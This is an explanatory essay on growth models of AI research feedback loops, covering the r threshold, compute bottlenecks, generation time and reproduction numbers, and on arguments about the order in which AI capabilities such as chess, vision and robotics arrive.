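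This is why Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, treat the initial speed-up from automation as a separate quantity from *r*. Their third main quantity, the distance to the limits of software, also affects how far the initial speed-up can go. Chan and colleagues start their calculation from the present pace, which leaves out any initial speed-up and makes their estimate cautious in this respect. The size of that speed-up is hard to estimate. Replacing 2,000 people with 20 million AI researchers would multiply effort by 10,000, and with λ at 1.40 the formula implies that progress would immediately become about 400,000 times faster. Nobody believes this figure, and there is little reason to trust the equation for such a large increase in effort.

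### When the model reaches infinity

In the first row of the table, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into about 35 months. The equation has this property, called a finite-time singularity, whenever λ is larger than β. Taken literally, it means software quality becomes infinite on a particular date.

Ord is not sure that anyone who works on these models believes this will happen. He compares the models to the exponential equation for a growing animal population, which can be very accurate until food or space begins to run out. Physicists often treat an infinity in an equation as a sign that some process missing from the equation must take over before that point. For AI research, Chan and colleagues mention that researchers must solve some problems in sequence and that hardware can operate only so fast.

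So an infinity in the model isn't evidence of unlimited progress, but the model can still be useful. With the values Chan and colleagues use, the equation reaches infinity after 19 months, only two months after the pace of progress has risen tenfold. (For any exponents with λ larger than β, the pace has risen tenfold when nine-tenths of the time to infinity has passed.) Their result is therefore close, in calendar time, to the point where the equation must fail. But when the pace has risen tenfold, the software is only about 370 times better, which may be well within what is possible. As Ord says, a model that holds for a short time can still hold over a large range of capabilities.

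Whether progress accelerates much depends on limits that the equation doesn't include. If software could become at most 100 times better on the same chips, the pace of progress in this calculation could rise only about sixfold, and in a realistic model it would slow down well before the limit. The smaller λ − β is, the more software has to improve to produce the same increase in pace. A tenfold increase requires software that is 100,000 times better if λ − β is 0.2, and 10 billion times better if it is 0.1. An *r* just above 1 may therefore make little practical difference, because AI could reach the limits of software before progress had accelerated much. Chan and colleagues accept that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches computational and physical limits, and say it is uncertain how much progress is possible before then.

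A measure can also go to infinity merely because of the scale it uses. Ord's example is measuring an AI system by the average time it works before making a mistake. If the system becomes perfectly reliable at a certain kind of task, this time is infinite, but its success rate has simply reached 100 per cent. He warns that the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete, behaves somewhat like this. It could go to infinity while the system still lacked abilities that the tasks don't test, such as learning continually from experience.

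In Jones's equation, growth that is faster than exponential always ends in a singularity because the equation uses powers of *A*. Other equations allow such growth without a singularity. Suppose *A* is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of *A* because they benefit slightly from one another's work. Growth is then doubly exponential, meaning the growth rate itself grows exponentially, but *A* remains finite on every date. Ord reports that Ray Kurzweil, the futurist most closely associated with the word "singularity", preferred this kind of equation because he doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

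The distinction matters when trying to recognise an explosion from data. Growth rates that rise by the same amount each month never lead to a singularity. But if some measure of AI capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, someone who had only Jones's equation in mind might calculate a date for one. Ord considers this intermediate kind of growth a narrow possibility in equations with continuous feedback, but much more likely in models that include the time each round of improvement takes.

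### From "if" to "could"

In March 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson published *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a theoretical argument based on the threshold, at the research organisation Forethought. They imagined AI systems that could do all AI research. Each software improvement would then let the same chips run a larger AI workforce. If the larger workforce more than made up for ideas getting harder to find, software progress would accelerate without new hardware.

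According to the argument, automation *could* set off a software intelligence explosion if it is complete and *r* is above 1. These conditions are independent, since AI might take over all of the research while *r* is below 1, or *r* might be high while some essential task still needs people. Eth and Davidson also considered AI systems that repeatedly shorten the time needed to train their successors. If this could continue forever, AI labour would become unlimited by a finite date, but as Ord notes, they don't suggest that it could.

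Chan and colleagues' paper, published on 28 September 2026, drew much more attention, partly because its authors include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. According to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, they wrote in a personal capacity, so the paper doesn't commit their employers to anything. Their reputations add little to a mathematical result that anyone can check. They might lend more weight to the paper's judgement about how close AI companies are to automating their research, because Pachocki and Clark can see things that outsiders can't, but the paper bases that judgement largely on published figures.

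The tenfold rise in pace is a conditional result. Chan and colleagues' broader claim is that there is a coherent path to a software intelligence explosion that is consistent with the existing evidence. This is considerably weaker than claiming that an explosion is likely, because the evidence is uncertain enough to be consistent with a fizzle too. They also say that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed to trigger an explosion, though they think the gains from newer systems are probably approaching it.

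One of their arguments doesn't depend on *r*. The cost of running an AI system at a given level of performance has been falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. Better software accounts for much of the fall, and cheaper hardware for part of it. If costs kept falling at the same rate after full automation, the AI workforce would grow a hundredfold in between eight months and two years, though software improvements alone would take longer. The number of researchers in the United States took seventy years to grow that much. This is a good reason to expect a large increase in research effort, but the resulting speed-up again depends on λ and β.

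They also argue that if there were a tenth as many AI researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast, progress would probably slow down dramatically, so a much larger or faster workforce might speed it up dramatically. The slowdown is hard to dispute, but the speedup doesn't follow from it. A company that lost most of its researchers would leave many of its chips idle, while one that gained millions would have them all waiting for the same chips.

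The paper argues that governments should prepare for an explosion even without knowing that one is likely, because the possible harm is so great and the time to respond might be so short. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had already reasoned similarly in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They cite research on economic growth models for the assumption that a runaway feedback loop is "plausible", and infer that people might have very little time to notice new problems and react to them. They therefore expect that AI systems may have to take over more of the safety work. A growth model can justify this kind of preparation by showing that rapid acceleration is a serious possibility, which requires much less confidence in the exponents than predicting that it will happen.

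### Which part is a priori

The threshold result is a priori because it follows mathematically from its assumptions. If Jones's equation describes AI research, research effort rises in proportion to software quality, and λ and β stay constant, then progress accelerates when *r* is above 1 and slows when it is below 1. The result is more useful than the verbal arguments because people who agree on the model but disagree about an explosion must disagree about *r*, and they can at least look for data on it.

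Whether AI research is above or below the threshold is an empirical question, and so is each of the three "ifs". *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares several ways of estimating the exponents, from simple regression to Bayesian methods. But a better statistical method can't correct an equation that has the wrong form. Ho and Whitfill argue that claims about a software intelligence explosion rest on weak data and misspecified models, and they propose experiments to improve both.

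Even a precise estimate of *r* would describe only the range of progress over which it was measured. Ord shows that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because weak returns can become stronger later, and strong returns can become weaker. He still counts a measured *r* above 1 as evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as evidence against it. To get better estimates, Chan and colleagues want to know how AI companies divide their research spending among people, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers, but only the companies have that information.

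## How the models change when their assumptions change

The result that AI progress accelerates when *r* is above 1 comes from a simplified equation. It assumes that research effort is a single quantity that rises with the number of AI researchers, and that each improvement immediately helps with the next. It also assumes that one number, *A*, represents everything that matters about the software, and that AI already does all the research. Economists and AI researchers have since built models that drop different assumptions from this list, and the conditions for an explosion change each time.

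### When labour can't replace computing power

AI researchers in a software intelligence explosion would all need the same chips to test their ideas, so a lot depends on how far labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. Economists often describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

E = (γ × C^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here *E* is still research effort, *C* is computing power for experiments and *L* is research labour. The weight γ (gamma) is the importance of computing power relative to labour, on a scale from 0 to 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other.

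Suppose σ is 0.5 and the weights are equal. The function then simplifies to:

E = 2CL ÷ (C + L)

If *C* and *L* both start at 1, so does *E*. Ten times as much labour with the same computing power raises *E* to 1.82, and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98. Even unlimited labour can't get it past 2. If σ is 1 or more, there is no such ceiling:

| Labour multiplied by | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
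| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 million | 2.0 | 1,000 | 250,000 |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) sets out the case for each view. Extra researchers could design experiments more carefully, choose the most promising ones and learn more from small ones. But they may eventually have to test their ideas in experiments that need a lot of computing power, and extra labour would not help them run more of these.

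In Whitfill and Wu's model, the condition for an explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, λ must be larger than β, which is the familiar condition. If σ is exactly 1, labour counts only in proportion to its weight, so λ × (1−γ) must be larger than β. With equal weights, this means *r* must be above 2. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, which means ideas would have to get easier to find as the software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then produce an explosion without any help from AI.

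Chan and colleagues' exponents produce an explosion if σ is above 1, but not if σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, because half of λ is less than β.

Research effort changes more gradually with σ than these conditions suggest. If automation multiplied labour by 10,000 and the weights were equal, research effort would rise about 32-fold with σ at 0.9, 100-fold with σ at 1 and 255-fold with σ at 1.1. With σ at 0.9, effort can never rise more than 512-fold, however much labour grows, which rules out a lasting explosion. But a 32-fold increase might still make AI progress much faster for years.

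The answer also depends on what counts as an input. If larger models require larger experiments, a company's raw computing power matters less than the number of experiments it can run at close to the scale of its largest models. If its computing power and the amount needed to train those models both grow tenfold, it can run no more of these experiments than before. Whitfill and Wu fitted a version of the model with each input to the same data on four AI companies. Labour appeared to be a good substitute for raw computing power but almost unable to replace large experiments.

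The same mathematics applies to tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled an economy that automates one task after another. Automated tasks become cheap as machines get better at them. The tasks that still need people then take up a growing share of total cost and eventually determine how fast the whole economy can grow. Economists call this the Baumol effect.

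Tadepalli (2026) applies this model to AI research in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Suppose AI can do 90 per cent of research tasks, AI labour is unlimited, and people concentrate on the other 10 per cent. If the tasks can't replace one another at all (σ = 0), research output can rise at most tenfold, the same limit that Thorstad derives. If σ is 0.5, it can rise at most a hundredfold, because extra automated work partly makes up for the shortage of human work. Output has a ceiling in both cases as long as AI can't do the last 10 per cent, which is why Aghion and his co-authors emphasise full automation as the condition for explosive growth.

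### The time each round takes

Even with plenty of computing power, a better AI system takes time to build. Ord calls the time for each round of the feedback loop the "generation time". He compares the loop to the howl of a microphone too close to its loudspeaker. If the microphone and loudspeaker were 30 metres apart, the volume would rise in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel between them. A continuous equation describes such short steps well, but in AI development one step can take months or years.

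If dA/dt = A², with *A* starting at 1 and time measured in generations, *A* reaches infinity after exactly one generation, by the time the first new system is finished. If improvements instead arrive only at the end of each generation, *A* increases by its own square each time, going from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This is much faster than exponential growth, but *A* is still finite after any number of generations.

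Ord proves that this holds for every growth rule of this kind. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only finitely many generations fit into any finite period, so *A* can't reach infinity however much each generation adds. A vertical asymptote (a finite-time singularity) requires generation times that shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite, and improvements that add up to an unlimited total.

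Suppose successive generations take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on. The total time grows without limit, so there is no asymptote even if each system is vastly better than the last. If each generation instead takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's early model, infinitely many fit into a finite time, and there is an asymptote even if *A* rises by only one unit per generation.

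Ord concludes that growth towards a vertical asymptote is harder to get than recent economic models imply, and that faster-than-exponential growth without an asymptote is the default. Someone who looked only at doubling times could easily miss the difference. In the example that reaches 3.3 million, the doubling time falls from six months to about 17 days within five generations, even if every generation takes six months.

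The length of a generation depends partly on training time, and training a new model from scratch can take months. Better algorithms can shorten a training run, but a company that uses an efficiency gain to finish sooner can't also use it to train a better model. If each generation doubles training efficiency and the company splits the gain evenly between shorter runs and better models, each run takes 71 per cent as long as the last, and each model gets the equivalent of 1.41 times as much training. At that rate, if the first run takes three months and ideas get no harder to find, infinitely many runs fit into a little over ten months.

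Retraining therefore doesn't rule out an asymptote by itself, but a minimum generation time does. If experiments, training and testing together can never take less than a month, the company eventually gains a factor of 1.41 every month. This growth is only exponential, but it still amounts to a factor of 64 every year.

Ord thinks there is very likely some minimum time that a round of improvement takes. An AI system can take only seconds to redesign its scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions. Improving how developers train models takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. The fastest rounds improve only a small part of the system, and they would probably soon run out of improvements to make if nothing else changed. Ord therefore sketches an explosion in phases. Progress speeds up as AI research moves from human speed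 to machine speed, continues exponentially at the faster pace for a while, and levels off as AI approaches some limit.

Whether this counts as an intelligence explosion depends on the definition. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reserves that term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. It uses "self-sustaining acceleration" when AI systems can accelerate progress even if outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute, do not grow. By these definitions, a minimum generation time rules out an intelligence explosion but still allows self-sustaining acceleration for a time. Progress could still be too fast for people to keep up with, and Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous.

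### More copies or better researchers

The basic equation implies that enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible for AI research. In his example, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The equation also implies that enough copies of a weak AI system could replace a strong one.

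Tadepalli instead divides AI progress into efficiency and capability. Efficiency is the amount of research AI produces per unit of computing power on the tasks it can already do, so raising it is like adding more copies. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. For an explosion, both conditions must hold:

- efficiency: λη > β
- capability: λμ > (1−σ)β

When the technology level *A* doubles, efficiency doubles η (eta) times and the share of tasks that only people can do halves μ (mu) times. The elasticity σ now describes how easily one research task can replace another. It appears in the capability condition because halving the human-only share can more than double the ceiling on research. If σ is 0.5, halving the share quadruples the ceiling.

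Overall progress is limited by whichever improves more slowly, AI's capability or its efficiency. If efficiency rises quickly but capability doesn't, the tasks that still need people limit progress. If capability rises but efficiency doesn't, a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough computing power to run the equivalent of another 1,000. Once AI can do half the tasks, the company can use all its people and chips. Automating more tasks lets it reassign work but doesn't raise its total labour above the equivalent of 2,000 researchers.

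Like *r*, these conditions determine whether acceleration can last, not the size of the first jump. If OpenAI's chips could run 20 million AI researchers, capability could rise very far before it reached the limit that applies without efficiency improvements. With 2,000 people and σ at 0.5, automating 90 per cent of the tasks would multiply research capacity by about 99 without any improvement in efficiency.

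Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return that must exceed 1, much like *r*. From recent trends, he estimates a return of 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, so efficiency is the more likely bottleneck. When he drew the inputs at random from ranges based on published estimates, both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of the draws. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy to estimate one. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of the draws, which is a more robust result.

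The model only partly solves the problem of the first-year students. Tadepalli treats doing a task better as doing it more efficiently, so many poor attempts at a task can still replace one excellent attempt. He also ranks tasks by how long they take a skilled person and assumes that a system that can do tasks of a certain length can do all the shorter ones. But someone like Radford may be valuable for ideas that took only minutes to have. AI could then take over most of the long tasks and still be unable to do the short ones that matter most, so capability could be the bottleneck after all.

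Ord has a related worry about work whose results a computer can't check automatically. Much recent progress has come from training AI on tasks with such a check, and he doubts that a system with unlimited computing power would necessarily do well without one. A measure of efficiency could therefore go to infinity while the system remained worse than people at some kinds of research.

Asking whether AI progress is heading for an asymptote avoids part of the difficulty that Chalmers had with scales. Whether progress is faster than exponential depends on the scale, but if a quantity reaches infinity on a certain date, so does its logarithm. People who use the original scale and people who use the logarithmic one could therefore disagree about how fast AI is improving and still agree on whether it is heading for an asymptote.

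### Before automation is complete

In Tadepalli's model, people always do some of the research. An explosion is still possible if the share of tasks that need people shrinks fast enough, so how quickly AI is taking over the remaining tasks matters more than whether it has taken over all of them.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model other sectors as well as software. In their model, research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. For example, better software might help engineers design better chips, which can then run more AI researchers. Higher output also pays for further research, which creates a second, economic feedback loop. Growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh diminishing returns.

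A low *r* for software therefore doesn't rule out accelerating progress. Suppose software quality doubles only 0.8 times whenever cumulative research input doubles. On its own, software progress would fade. But the AI workforce depends on the product of software quality and computing power, so if the same research also doubles computing power 0.3 times, the workforce doubles 1.1 times, which is enough for progress to accelerate.

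In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research, together with 5 per cent of research in other sectors, leads to a singularity within six years. The result holds despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough. The 5 per cent is low, but the simulation also assumes the full automation of software research, which many sceptics doubt. Since the process includes other sectors, it may also have to wait for new factories and power stations.

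Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, does without full automation altogether. He defines a reproduction number for improvements in AI, much like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

reproduction number = (potential gain × share that gets through) ÷ rate at which research gets harder

Suppose an improvement in AI could make later research 12 per cent more productive, but only half of this gain survives testing, review and training to reach the next system, leaving 6 per cent. If the same improvement uses up easy ideas and so makes research 4 per cent less productive, the reproduction number is 6 divided by 4, or 1.5, and the benefit grows from one generation to the next. If only a quarter of the gain reached the next system, the number would be 0.75 and the benefit would die out. A company could therefore raise the number above 1 without building a cleverer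 model, by getting better at checking and using what its AI systems produce. This could happen even while people still did a large part of the work.

In the simplest version of the model, spending more on research speeds up progress without moving the threshold. Generation time, the delay between an improvement and its effect on research, also limits how fast gains can build up. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a generation time of six months, an extra gain takes at least ten months to double, no matter how much the company spends. Burtsev's equation differs from Ord's but leads to the same conclusion about how much generation time matters.

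An explosion in this sense can begin and end without anyone noticing. Burtsev compares how long the transition from broadly competent AI to superintelligence takes in several scenarios. It takes 72 years without feedback, and 53 years with feedback that never pushes the reproduction number above 1. In a third scenario, the number rises slightly above 1 and falls back below it well before AI becomes broadly competent, yet the transition takes only 12 years. With the strongest feedback, it takes less than six months. These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to produce a range of outcomes, and placed broadly competent AI and superintelligence at one-half and four-fifths of the way to an assumed limit.

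Looking at one company at a time could also give the wrong answer. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.8 on their own, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements. Together, their reproduction number is 1.2. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, three laboratories that share a lot get from broadly competent AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, although each is below the threshold on its own. Three laboratories that are more secretive take 6.1 years, even though they put more effort into research and the leading one starts at the threshold.

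### Whether the models are any use

A modeller could get almost any answer by choosing among the many versions. Moving σ from just above 1 to just below it turns an explosion into a slowdown, and adding a minimum generation time removes the asymptote. Data don't always settle the question, since Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from the same data. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a feedback loop does not by itself determine a growth law, because better AI may not improve the activities that hold research back, and more research may not produce better AI.

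Ord makes a similar complaint about the standard equation, which assumes that growth depends on a power of *A*. Economists often regard purely exponential growth as very unlikely, because it requires the exponent to have exactly the right value. Ord says that this conclusion depends mostly on the assumption of a power, and that economists chose that assumption largely because it is convenient.

The alternative view is that the models are useful because their conclusions depend so heavily on their assumptions. Benjamin Jones (2025), who co-wrote the 2017 model of automated tasks, argues that AI's effect on any field of research depends mainly on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks, and he treats these as things to measure. Tadepalli calculates which measurement would help most. In his model, learning the rate of efficiency progress would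 remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 per cent for learning everything else. No explosion occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but one occurred in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

The models' results depend on their form, which is a good reason to distrust any date from a single model, including the six-year figure from Davidson and colleagues. It is a much weaker objection to using the models to find out what people disagree about, such as whether experiments can be run with little compute or whether training can be quick.

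But a model can only identify the importance of things it includes. Tadepalli's model covers the computing power that runs AI researchers and leaves out the computing power for their experiments. In it, learning σ would remove only 2 per cent of the uncertainty. For Whitfill and Wu, who do include experiments, σ comes close to deciding the matter. A government that relied on one of these models could spend years measuring the wrong quantity, so it is safer to collect evidence on all of them:

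| Assumption | Version that gives an explosion | Version that prevents one | Observation that would decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | Labour can replace computing power (σ above 1), and *r* is above 1 | Experiments need computing power that labour can't replace (σ below 1), and ideas get harder to find | How much faster software improves when a company adds research labour but no chips |
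| Time | Generations keep getting shorter, with no minimum | A minimum generation time, which rules out an asymptote but not very fast growth | How long each company takes to design, train and test successive models |
| What *A* measures | Efficiency and capability both improve fast enough to outweigh harder ideas | Either one improves too slowly | How fast the computing power needed for a fixed set of research tasks falls, and which tasks still need people |
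| Extent of automation | Enough of each gain reaches later systems, other laboratories or other sectors to outweigh harder ideas | Review, testing and human-only tasks absorb too much of each gain | How much a given improvement in AI raises research output in the next round, and whether that effect is growing |

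## Arguments about the order in which capabilities arrive

How much AI can speed up research depends on which research tasks it learns first. If it can write code years before it can choose good experiments, people will still have to choose the experiments during those years, which will slow the work. Arguments about which abilities AI will gain first are much older than the question of how much it can speed up research, and most start from what a task seems to demand of a human mind.

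### Chess and "AI-complete" problems

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, according to Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*. A year later, he and his colleagues Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual activity. The thought behind this implies an order:

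1. People need general intelligence to play master chess.
2. So a machine needs general intelligence to play master chess.
3. So no machine will play master chess before some machine has general intelligence.

In his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and that it might be bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry.

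IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The computer scientist Ernest Davis already considered Hofstadter's prediction refuted after the previous year's match, which Kasparov won. Davis pointed out in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that Deep Blue could produce extraordinarily good moves but do nothing else, not even answer "What is checkmate?" It found its moves by searching through enormous numbers of possible continuations. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, explained that chess programs can rely on this kind of search because only a limited number of moves at each turn are worth following up.

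The argument fails at its second line, because how people do a task doesn't show what the task requires. Davis still thought Hofstadter was right on a deeper point. Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game to find and exploit the program's weaknesses, and Davis expected a reasoner with this power of abstraction to be immeasurably more creative and adaptable than one without it. He may be right, but an improved Deep Blue won a year later without this power, so the point doesn't help predict the order in which capabilities arrive.

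Researchers made a similar claim about whole fields. The entry *AI-complete* in the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, applies the term to problems that nobody can solve without first creating human-level intelligence. Its examples are seeing and understanding language as well as a human does. The name imitates "NP-complete", a term from the mathematics of computation. A fast method for any one NP-complete problem would provably give a fast method for all of them, but nobody has proved anything comparable about vision and language. The entry's evidence was that every attempt up to 2003 had failed because the problems seemed to need so much context and intelligence.

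Vision turned out to be separable from other capabilities, at least at the level of recognising objects. Performance rose sharply around 2012, when researchers began to train large neural networks on graphics chips, and the resulting systems could label a photograph without being able to follow a conversation about it. Language is a better case for AI-completeness, because models trained to predict text also learned to translate, write programs and answer exam questions, although they did not learn physical tasks such as repairing a sink.

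A defender could reply that nobody has solved either problem "as well as a human" in every respect. By that standard, the claim about language may well be true. People can talk about anything they understand, so a machine that understood language as well as people in every respect would have to understand everything they talk about. But then the claim is true by definition and no longer predicts which useful abilities will arrive together.

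### Moravec's paradox

In the early 1970s, researchers connected cameras and robot arms to computers that could already prove theorems. The reasoning programs performed about as well as first-year university students, but the best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Twenty years later, computers played chess at grandmaster level as long as someone typed in the moves, while a robot could barely have moved the pieces. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, explained this by evolution:

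1. Natural selection has worked on perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, but on abstract reasoning for perhaps less than 100,000.
2. The longer selection works on a skill, the more efficiently brains perform it.
3. The more efficiently brains perform a skill, the harder it is for a machine to match them.
4. So machines will match people at reasoning before they match them at perception and movement.

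Moravec's paradox held for his two main examples, since machines mastered chess about fifteen years before they became good at recognising objects. But it did not indicate when or how vision would improve. In the same article, Moravec listed neural networks, which later produced the breakthrough in vision, among the fads of the 1980s that had produced simple demonstrations and then got stuck on real problems.

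Moravec's forecast for robots put human-like reasoning last. He expected robots with the competence of reptiles between 2000 and 2010, robots that learned like small mammals in the 2010s, modelled their surroundings like monkeys in the 2020s, and reasoned like people in the 2030s. He thought a reasoning program could not make sense of raw camera data, so it would have to wait until robots had built up an orderly model of the objects around them. Language models instead picked up a great deal of everyday knowledge from text, without a body. In a 1997 passage reproduced on the LifeArchitect page *AI*, Moravec also put social interaction among the human abilities that computers would match last, along with locomotion and hand-eye coordination. Chatbots became fluent in conversation long before robots became good with their hands, though it is debatable whether talking to a chatbot counts as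 social interaction.

*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) argues that a skill's age alone does not explain how hard it is for AI. Basic communication is very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil therefore expects an old skill to be hard for AI only if getting better at it greatly helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Getting better at communication would have helped them less, because communicating well is little use to an animal if the rest of its species communicates badly. He also expects AI to learn a skill earlier if developers can train it on much more data than a person sees in a lifetime.

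Erdil suggests measuring how strongly selection has worked on a skill by comparing the best people with the median person after equal training. Most people walk about equally well because strong selection leaves little variation, but some mathematicians may be ten times as productive as others. The larger the gap, the sooner he expects AI to do the task. By this measure, software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and science come early, and the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons comes late. Teachers and pharmacists also work in person, but he expects their jobs to be easier to automate than a plumber's because they need less dexterity.

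AI has progressed quickly in mathematics and software since Erdil published his list in December 2024. He deserves some credit for predicting this, although language models were already writing useful code at the time.

*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has ever tested the paradox, and that it seems true mainly because of which tasks AI researchers find interesting. A made-up example shows how strong this effect could be. It has 4,000 tasks, split equally into four groups: easy for both people and machines, hard for both, easy only for people, and easy only for machines. Across all the tasks, difficulty for people is uncorrelated with difficulty for machines. But nobody bothers to discuss the tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image, and nobody makes progress on those that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. If these two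 groups are left out, every remaining task that is hard for people is easy for machines, and vice versa.

This is a good reason not to treat the paradox as a law about all tasks. It is a weaker objection to Erdil's version, which offers a measurable quantity that someone could compare with AI performance on a list of tasks chosen in advance. The essay's warning about robotics is also fair, since an argument that dexterity will come late doesn't show that it will come slowly. The main ideas behind deep learning existed before Moravec published the paradox in 1988, yet vision remained a standard example of a hard problem until AI suddenly got much better at it.

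### Which task comes first depends on the threshold

So far "first" has meant whatever each writer wanted it to mean. But AI systems usually go from failing at a task to succeeding at it sometimes and then most of the time, and two tasks can change places along the way. Suppose a single number *x* measures a system's general capability, and its chances of success at tasks A and B are:

log-odds of success at A = 2(x − 3)

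log-odds of success at B = 0.8(x − 3.5)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. They are 0 when the chance of success is 50 per cent, about −2.2 when it is 10 per cent and about 2.2 when it is 90 per cent.

| Success rate | Capability needed for A | Capability needed for B | Reached first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.9 | 0.8 | B |
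| 50% | 3.0 | 3.5 | A |
| 90% | 4.1 | 6.2 | A |

Task A might be a narrow kind of exam question that systems either can't do or almost always get right. Task B might be office work that includes some very easy cases and some very hard ones. The success-rate curves for the two tasks cross at about 34 per cent. A journalist looking for the first impressive demonstration will correctly report that B came first, while a company that needs 90 per cent reliability will correctly find that A came first and that B took far longer.

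Stretching the scale for *x* doesn't change which task reaches a given success rate first, but it changes the apparent size of the gap. A gap of half a point could mean two months or three years, depending on how quickly *x* rises. The example also assumes that the same progress improves both tasks. If developers can train systems for A and B separately, the order depends on where they put their effort, so no argument about the tasks alone can establish it.

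If succeeding at B requires succeeding at A, the success rate for B can never be higher than the rate for A, so B can't reach any given success threshold before A does. For example, a system can't fix a software fault and safely release the repaired program more often than it fixes the fault. The gap between the two rates can be large when a task has many parts. If a project has ten independent steps, and the system gets each one right 90 per cent of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it completes the whole project only about 35 per cent of the time.

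The best argument for an a priori order is that one ability is part of another, but this argument is easy to misuse. General intelligence once looked like part of master-level chess, but it was only part of how people played, and the rules never required it. Arithmetic is a simpler example. Moravec (2000) observes in *Ripples and Puddles* that people calculate better with an abacus than in their heads, because the rest of the mind gets in the way. Before accepting that one ability is part of another, one should therefore ask whether a machine without the first could still produce acceptable results at the second.

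### What experts expected

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2018) reports the results of a 2016 survey, which AI Impacts helped to run, of when machine-learning researchers thought AI would be able to do particular tasks. The researchers gave AI an even chance of translating as well as people by 2024, writing good school essays by 2026, driving a truck by 2027, writing a bestseller by 2049 and working as a surgeon by 2053. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee by about 2022, and AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, by about 2050.

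AI appears to have succeeded at the Putnam mathematics competition before laundry folding, the opposite of the order the experts expected. In 2025 robots still folded clothes more slowly than people. In November of that year the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, on which the best human score was 90. Moravec's argument would have been a better guide than the experts here, but this is only one pair, and a striking one that is easy to pick out afterwards. The experts correctly expected AI to write good school essays before it could work as a surgeon.

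A slow robot doesn't strictly prove the experts wrong about laundry either. As *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) explains, experts in the 2016 survey estimated when a task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. In a later survey, researchers instead estimated when someone would achieve a milestone and make it public. Tasks could easily become feasible in one order and be publicly achieved in another. If leading laboratories compete at mathematics and hardly care about laundry, a laundry robot could be feasible for years before anyone builds one.

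The expected order has also shifted between surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) compares forecasts from 2022 and 2023 for 32 tasks. The expected dates moved one year earlier on average, but they moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11.

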